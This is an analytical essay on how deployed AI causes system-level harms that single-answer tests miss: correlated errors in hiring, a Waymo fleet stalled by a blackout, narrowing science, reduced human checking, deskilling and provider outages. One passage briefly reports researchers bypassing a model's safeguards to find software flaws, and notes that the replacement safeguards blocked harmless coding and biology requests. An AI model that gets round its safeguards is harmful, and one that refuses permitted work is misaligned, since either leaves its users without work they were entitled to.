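Suppose ten employers screen the same job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified ones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model with the same criteria, they make the same mistakes, and 10% of qualified applicants get rejected everywhere. An auditor who checked the employers separately would report a 10% error rate in both cases. The total number of wrongful rejections is also the same, averaging one per qualified applicant. But the applicants rejected by the shared model can't turn to the other nine employers after one rejects them, and may have to leave the profession.

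Correlation also makes totals harder to predict. Suppose a system handles *N* interactions, each fails with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two failures is *ρ*. Then:

*variance of total failures = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]*

The term in square brackets has the same form as the correction for test prompts that share a template. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically is from its average. The average is *Np* whatever the correlation. With 10,000 requests a day and a failure probability of 0.001, the system fails ten times a day on average. If *ρ* is zero, the standard deviation is about 3, so most days will have between 4 and 16 failures. The standard deviation rises to about 32 if *ρ* is 0.01.

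A spread of 32 around an average of ten must be lopsided, since no day can have fewer than zero failures. For example, ten days with no failures for every day with about 110 would produce that spread. Even on the bad day only 1.1% of requests fail, and a tester who chose a good day would see no failures.

More traffic doesn't make the number of correlated failures more predictable. If a system handles a million requests a day and averages 1,000 independent failures, the standard deviation is only 32, so the daily total is easy to predict. A correlation of 0.01 between failures raises the standard deviation to about 3,200, or three times the average, and that ratio stays nearly constant as traffic grows.

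How much the timing of failures matters depends on their effects. The retailer loses as much from 110 wrong prices in one day as from 110 spread over eleven days. But a hospital whose staff can catch and correct 20 errors a day can handle ten a day indefinitely, while 110 in one day would leave 90 uncorrected.

### Better rankings, worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a model can make decisions worse even under ordinary conditions, whereas most worries about shared models concern rare failures. The term "algorithmic monoculture" describes many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. In the paper's mathematical model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, or with an algorithm that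 is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

Sharing the algorithm hurts the firm that chooses second, because it has to take the second candidate on the list after the other firm has hired the first. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out conditions under which the first choice of a new evaluation is better on average than the second choice of an equally accurate earlier one. They compare this to a hiring committee that needs two people. Under the same conditions, the committee does better to meet again the next day and make a new list than to hire the top two candidates from the first list.

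Each firm may still have good reason to adopt the algorithm. The firm gets a more accurate ranking, and part of the harm falls on its rival, which is left with weaker candidates when the firm chooses well. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under their conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use, even though both would do better on average if both kept their human evaluators. Someone who compared only the accuracy of individual rankings would recommend the algorithm.

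The losses in their worked examples are small. In one example with three candidates, the combined quality of the hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates rated from 0 to 1, the average quality of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm causes no loss, and if the algorithm is far more accurate than people, both firms gain from it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which works out the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. So the theory shows that better individual decisions can produce a worse total, but it gives little reason to expect a large drop in average quality. The bigger problem may well be that the same people are rejected everywhere.

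### Different models, similar errors

Employers could try to avoid monoculture by buying models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much that would help in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared how more than 350 models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard called Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong answers. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

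Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models made more similar errors even when they came from different companies. Some of the similarity in errors may be because certain wrong answers are nearly right, so competent models are more likely to choose them. An employer who switches to a better model from another supplier may therefore get fewer errors, but those errors may still overlap with other models' errors.

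The team then had 20 models score real résumés against real job descriptions, and used the scores to simulate a job market. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list. With 20 firms and one job description, the share of applicants whom no firm interviewed depended heavily on how the firms ranked them. (The first and last figures follow from the rules of the simulation.)

| How the 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
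|---|---|
| All use the same model | 75% |
| Each uses a randomly chosen model | About 20% |
| Each ranks at random | 0.3% |

Using different models prevented most of the exclusion, but still left far more than independent rankings would have. The 0.3% isn't a sensible target, because some of the applicants were poor fits for the job, and 20 careful human recruiters would also have agreed about many of them.

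These figures also leave out how a market adjusts, since an applicant can take only one job and a firm with an unfilled place will keep looking. In a second simulation, 30 firms with one place each hired from 60 applicants, so 30 people found work whichever models the firms used. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. The firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with recent models from several companies. Those recent models made fewer errors than a random selection of models, though their errors were more alike.

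Applying to more firms also helped less when the firms shared a model. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. This is fairer to people who don't have time to apply widely, but it hurts anyone the model wrongly ranks low.

Correlated errors can also distort safety statistics, because developers often use one model to grade another. A grader that shares a mistake with the model it grades will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that model graders gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

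### A fleet at dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. A car that was unsure could wait and ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. A safety reviewer looking at one such request would probably approve of it as cautious driving.

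According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed the replies. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

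For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Queues often cause little delay until requests arrive faster than they can be answered. If remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour and 90 arrive, few cars wait long. If 200 arrive, then after one hour 100 requests are unanswered and the next car to request help will wait an hour, even if every car is driving as well as before.

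*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and stopped cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, apparently mostly on hold. The agency admits it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also believes its count is too low, because its staff had more urgent things to do than write reports.

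A crash rate per mile would miss nearly all of this. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, notes that Waymo's data show its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. That could also have been true on December 20, because a stationary car covers no miles and is unlikely to hit anything, and a delayed ambulance isn't a crash. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. If so, even thorough testing of one car at a time might not have revealed it.

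A shared driving system also has an advantage, since one correction can reach every car. Waymo says it has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to tell the cars that a region has lost power. But those changes are specific to power cuts. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes more gridlock involving Waymo cars on July 4, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several cars caused traffic jams when they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that Waymo paused its service again.

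SFMTA wants emergency plans to grow with the size of a company's fleet, and the variance formula supports this. Making a fleet four times as large about doubles the standard deviation of the number of failures if the cars fail independently, and about quadruples it if failures are correlated and the fleet is large. The city still has the same streets and roughly as many dispatchers to handle them.

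### When one person's use affects another

The cars in San Francisco also interfered with one another. Each car's request for help lengthened the wait for every car behind it in the queue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were physically blocking others, and suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

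Interference can make correct advice harmful. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes by the main road, and a shortcut takes 15 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. If an assistant recommends the shortcut to one driver, that driver saves almost five minutes. If it gives the same advice to 400 drivers at once, the shortcut takes 23 minutes and each driver loses three. Someone who added up 400 single-driver tests would predict a total saving of about 2,000 minutes, but the drivers lose 1,200. People who live along the shortcut also get more traffic, even if they never use the assistant.

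In general, a test of one user compares that person's outcome with and without the system while everyone else carries on as before. The effect of a deployment is the difference between a world where many people use the system and one where they don't. The two comparisons agree only if users don't affect one another. The cover letters that employers stopped reading are another example of users affecting one another, because each polished letter made the others less useful as a sign of effort. Social media companies have the same problem when they test a new feature on some users who then interact with the rest, and a court can have it when one judge must divide their time among many well-drafted filings.

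Interference can also be beneficial. If a programmer uses a model to fix a bug in free software, everyone who runs that software gains, and a study of the programmer alone would understate the benefit.

Even a single user's interactions may not add up simply, because someone can combine separately permitted answers into a harmful whole.

### Better stories, less variety

Originality is especially prone to interference because it depends on what other people have made. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an online experiment in which some people received ideas from a language model before writing a short story, and others wrote without AI. Doshi and Hauser excluded writers in the group without AI who admitted to using it. In the final data, 600 people gave 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories, with most people rating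 six each.

The evaluators found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially those by less creative writers. But the AI-assisted stories were more like one another. An evaluator who scores a single story can't detect this, because it requires comparing stories.

The stories in the experiment became more alike because the writers shared a source of ideas, not because they influenced one another, so this is a case of correlation. Interference would come later, if the stories competed for readers and each new one made the others seem less fresh. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that writers who learn that AI improves their ratings have a reason to use it more, which may further reduce the collective novelty of their stories.

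It is less clear whether readers would mind. Someone who reads only one story gets a better one, but a magazine editor with 200 submissions might prefer the old mixture, bad stories included, if it had a few that nobody else would have written. Doshi and Hauser first published this work in 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller with current models.

### Scientists who gain while topics narrow

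Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used much more data, though not from an experiment. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, they studied 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI methods, and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations, and led their first research project 1.37 years earlier.

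To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus smaller fields. AI papers tended to cluster around topics with abundant data.

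The narrowing didn't show up paper by paper. Hao and colleagues also measured the spread of each paper together with the later papers that cited it, and found that it was on average 3.46% wider for AI papers. A funder who judged AI projects one at a time by the variety of their follow-up work would have concluded that AI broadens science. But papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another, and some lay extremely close together, which suggests that researchers were unknowingly duplicating work.

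The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It doesn't show that science as a whole covers 4.63% less ground than it would have without AI. If scientists write their AI papers in addition to the work they would have done anyway, the total range need not shrink. It shrinks only if AI projects displace more unusual ones, for instance because ambitious young researchers choose the work that gets more citations. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the period they studied predates large language models, so their results mainly concern older methods such as image classifiers.

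Two newer studies also suggest that AI narrows the range of scientific ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five language models and five agent frameworks to generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area, and they stayed closer to the literature the agents had started from than later human work did. These were the agents' unfiltered proposals, before any scientist had discarded the dull ones. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, analysed 39 million papers and found that the range of ideas contracted after ChatGPT's release, while claims that an effect was absent became much rarer. Much else changed in science over those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. Evans also worked on the study by Hao and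 colleagues, so those two studies aren't entirely independent.

### Can variety cancel these effects?

People ask different questions in different words, and they use different models. This variety clearly offsets some of the correlation, as the hiring simulation shows. The variance formula gives a similar result. If the 10,000 daily requests went in equal parts to five models whose failures were unrelated to each other's, the standard deviation would fall from 32 to about 14, still far above the 3 that fully independent failures would give. The reduction would be smaller in practice because different models' errors are related, as Kim and colleagues found.

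Varying the prompts seems to make answers less diverse than one might hope. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and others (2024), who found that a model's answers to one task remained too uniform even when the researchers changed the prompts and the randomness settings. They also cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that on creative tasks different models' responses resembled one another much more than different people's did.

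Newer models may narrow research less. Evans found that models which reason before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than models that don't. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that the narrowing seen so far is evidence about current tools, and that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. A developer could probably build such a system, but scientists might not choose it if familiar topics still bring the most citations. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) considers AI's net effect on scientific creativity ambiguous in theory, because AI can make it easier to search near existing knowledge while discouraging more distant searches.

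Human decisions are correlated too. Recruiters share prejudices and prefer the same few universities, and scientists followed fashions long before they had AI. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that human evaluators judge independently, which makes human judgment look better than it is. If ten recruiters share a prejudice, replacing them with one shared model might leave fewer people rejected everywhere, even though the model's errors would be perfectly correlated.

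So the harm from correlation depends on how much more alike decisions become than they were before, and separate error rates for each model don't show this. Some of the missing information is easy to get. Kim and colleagues calculated most of their correlations by comparing models' answers to the same questions, which public leaderboards had already collected. Measuring how correlated the human decisions were would require records from several employers about the same applicants, which are much harder to get.

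## Do safer answers make people depend more and check less?

The calculations so far hold people's behaviour fixed while the failure rate changes. But people adjust to the systems they use. Someone who finds a mistake in every tenth answer will check most of them, while someone who hasn't seen a mistake in weeks will probably check less and bring the system more of their work. A better model can then leave more mistakes uncorrected than a worse one:

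*Undetected errors = number of uses × error rate × share of uses that nobody checks*

Suppose office staff ask a model 100 questions a month. The model gets 10% of them wrong, and the staff check 80% of its answers, chosen at random. If the checks catch every error in those answers, the staff miss 2 of the 10 errors on average. The next model gets only 2% wrong, so the staff ask it 400 questions a month and check 20% of its answers. It makes 8 errors, and the staff miss an average of 6.4. The error rate has fallen by four fifths, but the number of undetected errors has more than tripled.

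Either change in behaviour alone would have left fewer undetected errors than before. If the staff had asked 400 questions but still checked 80% of the answers, or still asked 100 but checked only 20%, 1.6 errors would have gone undetected. Undetected errors rise only when the number of uses times the unchecked share grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Here it grew by a factor of 16 (four times the uses and four times the unchecked share), while the error rate fell by a factor of 5. If the new model got fewer than 0.625% of its answers wrong, undetected errors would fall instead. The unchecked share can grow at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%, and after that only more use can offset a better model.

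More undetected errors don't necessarily mean more harm. Each answer from the new model is slightly less likely to contain an undetected error (1.6%, down from 2%), and without the model the staff would have handled the 300 extra questions some other way. If they had worked them out by hand and got 5% wrong, they would have made 15 errors. But people who trust a model may give it harder questions than its developer tested, and then the error rate falls by less than the published hallucination rates suggest.

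### How much of a safety gain do people give back?

Economists call this kind of adjustment risk compensation, meaning that people take more risks when something protects them. Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which argued that American drivers had responded to seat belts and other compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. He estimated that this cancelled nearly all of the benefit, and he found some evidence that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died.

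Researchers still dispute the size of the effect. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than the US road safety agency had estimated. It found no significant evidence that seat belt use made people drive carelessly.

In the office example, changes in people's behavior more than cancel the safety gain, which is a stronger claim than Peltzman's. The evidence on seat belts gives little reason to expect carelessness alone to have that effect. But people can easily give a better model four times as much work, and seat belts don't cause a comparable increase in driving. So the growth in use may matter more for AI than the decline in checking.

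### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how an AI's accuracy affects checking. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He could score their decisions because the applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or to get advice from an AI that was right always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it on eight applications, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

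Recruiters with any of the three AIs were more accurate on average than those without one. The perfect AI helped most, although recruiters sometimes overruled it. Recruiters made better decisions with the less accurate of the two imperfect AIs. Those who had it spent longer on each application, looked at more of the applicant's information, and were less likely to follow its advice. Reducing the AI's error rate from 25% to 15% therefore did not improve the final decisions, and may have made them worse.

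The harm is less certain than the lack of improvement. The gap between the two imperfect AIs was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When Dell'Acqua counted decisions as right or wrong, the gap could have been due to chance. The gap also came mostly from experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua's results show that recruiters with the high-quality AI did better than those with no AI, contrary to a claim in a popular book by Ethan Mollick that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

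Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a simple mathematical model. A worker uses the AI's advice to estimate the probability that a candidate is good. The worker can then investigate to find out the truth, which takes effort *C*, measured on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. Investigating is worthwhile only if the probability is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, the worker investigates candidates whose chance of being good is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise follows the AI, accepting up to a 10% chance of being wrong. A more accurate AI puts more candidates outside that range, so the worker investigates fewer of them.

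In this model, workers make mistakes only when the AI is neither useless nor flawless, because they investigate every applicant if it is useless, and its answers are always right if it is flawless. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real effort doesn't guarantee the right answer, and the recruiters without AI were the least accurate group in the experiment. The experiment supports the claim that people check better systems less, but it fixed the number of applications, so it doesn't test whether people use better systems more.

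### What happens to skill

A check helps only if the person doing it can recognize an error. We can account for this by changing the last factor in the formula to 1 − (share checked × chance that a check catches an error). If the office staff lost so much skill that their checks caught only half the errors, undetected errors would rise from 6.4 to 7.2 a month. The increase is small because they had nearly stopped checking. Skill matters far more where people still review everything. With 400 uses, a 2% error rate and a check on every answer, catching half the errors instead of all of them would raise undetected errors from zero to four.

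Much of the evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

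As the review points out, nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the season, a longer trend, or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the lower detection rate. For example, if doctors saved the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the rate in the remaining procedures would drop even if the doctors were just as skilled.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp (growth) of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

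| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between individual doctors, so it isn't good evidence that the doctors learned from the software.

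The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it, which would make a loss of skill unlikely. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase.

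The two results may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade some time after doctors stop using AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less while they used such software, a habit that could carry over into procedures without it. If the loss is temporary, the danger is greatest just after an unexpected outage begins, when doctors used to prompts have to work without them.

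Training with AI may even build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in their later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. All these studies concern one visual task in which the software marks a picture. A language model can write the whole essay or program, which leaves its users much less to practise, so they could well lose more skill.

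### Companionship

A chatbot that is always kind and truthful can still make its user emotionally dependent and take up evenings they would otherwise have spent with friends. This could affect many young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. This correlation may arise because AI companions make people lonely, because lonely people are more likely to turn to them, or both.

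About 93% of the young people in the survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all had AI companions, nearly four in five of those with AI companions would still have a strong in-person friendship. So most young people with AI companions haven't replaced all their friends with a chatbot, though some may see their friends less.

A randomized trial can separate cause from correlation, but only for what the researchers assign at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

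People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so this finding has the same weakness as Gallup's. The comparisons between assigned groups are stronger evidence, but their results were mixed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those assigned open-ended conversations, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether using one makes people more or less lonely.

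Neither study shows whether safer replies increase dependence. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to a safer or less safe version of a chatbot. The safer version might well attract heavier use and still be better for most of its users.

### When a provider disappears

Organizations can also become dependent on AI, and many use the same few providers, so their failures can be correlated. Suppose a hospital uses three software products for appointments, notes and billing, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will be down together for about half a minute a year. If all three run on the same AI model and fail only when it does, they will be down together for more than three and a half days a year. The hospital may not know that the products share a model, because it bought them from three different companies.

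In June 2026, users lost access to a leading AI model overnight. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On the evening of June 12, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

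The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Even if those results were accurate, a customer couldn't have used them to predict the suspension, which depended on how a government would react to a single narrow jailbreak.

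Most customers lost fairly little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, judged in *Total Recall* that a substantial impact on businesses was unlikely because most hadn't yet built Fable 5 into their products. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but they were using it to defend computer systems. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use it again. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

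The model also came back with new safeguards, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding.

### How fast did users switch?

Some developers looked for substitutes at once, and The AI Daily Brief's *The Models Trying to Replace Fable* (2026) describes the first week's experiments. In one, OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, offered a service that sent each request to several models and combined their answers. OpenRouter said that a panel of three cheaper models scored within 1% of Fable 5 on its benchmark, at about half the cost.

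*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracks how OpenRouter's traffic moved during June, counted in tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

| Share of weekly traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| GLM (from the Chinese company Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

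The figures are weak evidence for the analysis's conclusion that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. About half of Anthropic's fall from its peak only reversed its launch-week gain, and it ended the month 1.5 points below where it began. Google lost 3.2 points over the same weeks without any suspension. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the suspension and at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so many developers would probably have tried it even without the suspension. The zeros in the GLM row also seem wrong, because the analysis's own daily figures show an older GLM model with between 1% and 2% of traffic in early June. The row probably counts only GLM-5.2.

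The daily figures show that traffic can move within days. Use of the older GLM model rose from 50 billion tokens on June 15 to 345 billion on June 17, then fell to 67 billion by June 19 as GLM-5.2 took over. But OpenRouter's customers have set up their software to make switching easy. A bank that has spent a year testing one model for one purpose would need much longer to switch. The Lowdown's *Why is DeepSeek winning the token race* estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's token use.

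The suspension was also a mild test because little work depended on Fable 5. Tunguz, an investor citing data from the spending-management company Ramp, says the model accounted for only 6% of Anthropic's tokens one month after launch. If a provider with a fifth of all traffic stopped working, the others would immediately have to handle 25% more work, and customers' backup plans might all rely on the same provider.

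Some customers may respond by choosing models that nobody can switch off remotely. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the US, including Chinese ones that users can download and run themselves. Forrester warns that moving to a foreign provider replaces one government's control with another's. It recommends that companies use software that can send work to several providers and test backup models before they need them.

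### When is dependence harmful?

Depending on reliable tools is ordinary. Most people can't repair their own water supply or do long division quickly, and they're better off spending their time on other things. Checking less can also be reasonable when errors are rare. Suppose a check costs an office $5 in staff time and catches every error, and an undetected error costs $100. If 10% of answers are wrong, an unchecked answer costs $10 on average, so the office should check. If 2% are wrong, an unchecked answer costs $2 on average, so the office saves $3 per answer by not checking. Undetected errors then rise from zero to 2% of answers, but the office is right to accept them because checking would cost more.

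That changes if somebody else pays for part of the damage. Suppose each undetected error also costs a client $300. At an error rate of 10%, the office still checks for its own sake, which protects the client. At 2%, the office stops checking because its own expected loss of $2 is less than the $5 cost of a check. With the client's loss included, the better model has raised the expected cost of an answer from $5 to $8. The error rate would have to fall below 1.25% to bring that cost under $5. Job applicants and patients are in the client's position when recruiters and doctors stop reading carefully.

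Dependence is also more dangerous when people can't manage without the tool or can't tell when it has failed. Someone who has forgotten long division can easily replace a broken calculator, but a hospital where no staff can work without an AI system can't easily replace it if the only supplier goes offline. The hospital can find out how vulnerable it is by switching the system off for an afternoon when little is at stake.

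The office could measure its checking in a similar way, by planting known errors in a small sample of answers and correcting any the staff miss before those errors do damage. If the staff missed 2 of 20 planted errors with the old model and 15 of 20 with the new one, the share of errors that get through would have risen from about 10% to about 75%. The new model's error rate would then have to be less than about a seventh of the old one's to reduce the number of undetected errors, even if people asked it no more questions than before.

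## How can AI change institutions in ways that answer-level tests do not show?

Many institutions can't choose how much work reaches them, unlike the office staff in the last example, who could choose how many questions to ask a model and how many answers to check. A court has to deal with every filing, and free software maintainers have to read every warning about a security flaw. If AI makes such submissions easy to produce, the institution can fall behind and have to change its rules, even if the submissions are as good as before.

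### A backlog without bad reports

Suppose the maintainers of a software project can handle 50 security reports a week and receive 40. AI then makes reports easier to write, and submissions double to 80 a week. The mix of good and bad reports stays the same, so grading them one at a time would show no change in quality. But the maintainers can still handle only 50, so the backlog grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks, 300 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks if the maintainers take them in order.

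Delays start before submissions exceed capacity, because reports arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a report's arrival to its completion is:

*average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)*

With a capacity of 50 submissions a week and 40 arrivals, the average delay is a tenth of a week, or less than a day. With 49 arrivals it is a full week, so a rise of less than a quarter in submissions makes the average delay ten times as long. At 50 or more, the delay has no stable average and keeps growing until people submit less or the maintainers change how they work.

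When Waymo's backlog in San Francisco grew for an afternoon, the company could suspend its service, but a project whose code runs inside other companies' products can't easily do that.

### More flaws found than fixed

Security researchers register publicly known software flaws as CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a count of 97,664 CVEs for 2026 as of November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck, whose own count had just passed 100,000, attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

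VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number exploited has doubled along with the total, from about 670 to nearly 1,400. Other lists show smaller rises. Additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37% while published flaws rose by 105% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Much of the surge in published flaws comes from AI searching old code, so many of these flaws already existed. Finding them makes software safer if maintainers can fix them before attackers use them.

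Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude models to look for flaws in important software, shows where the work piles up. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) published these totals for open-source software:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
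| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

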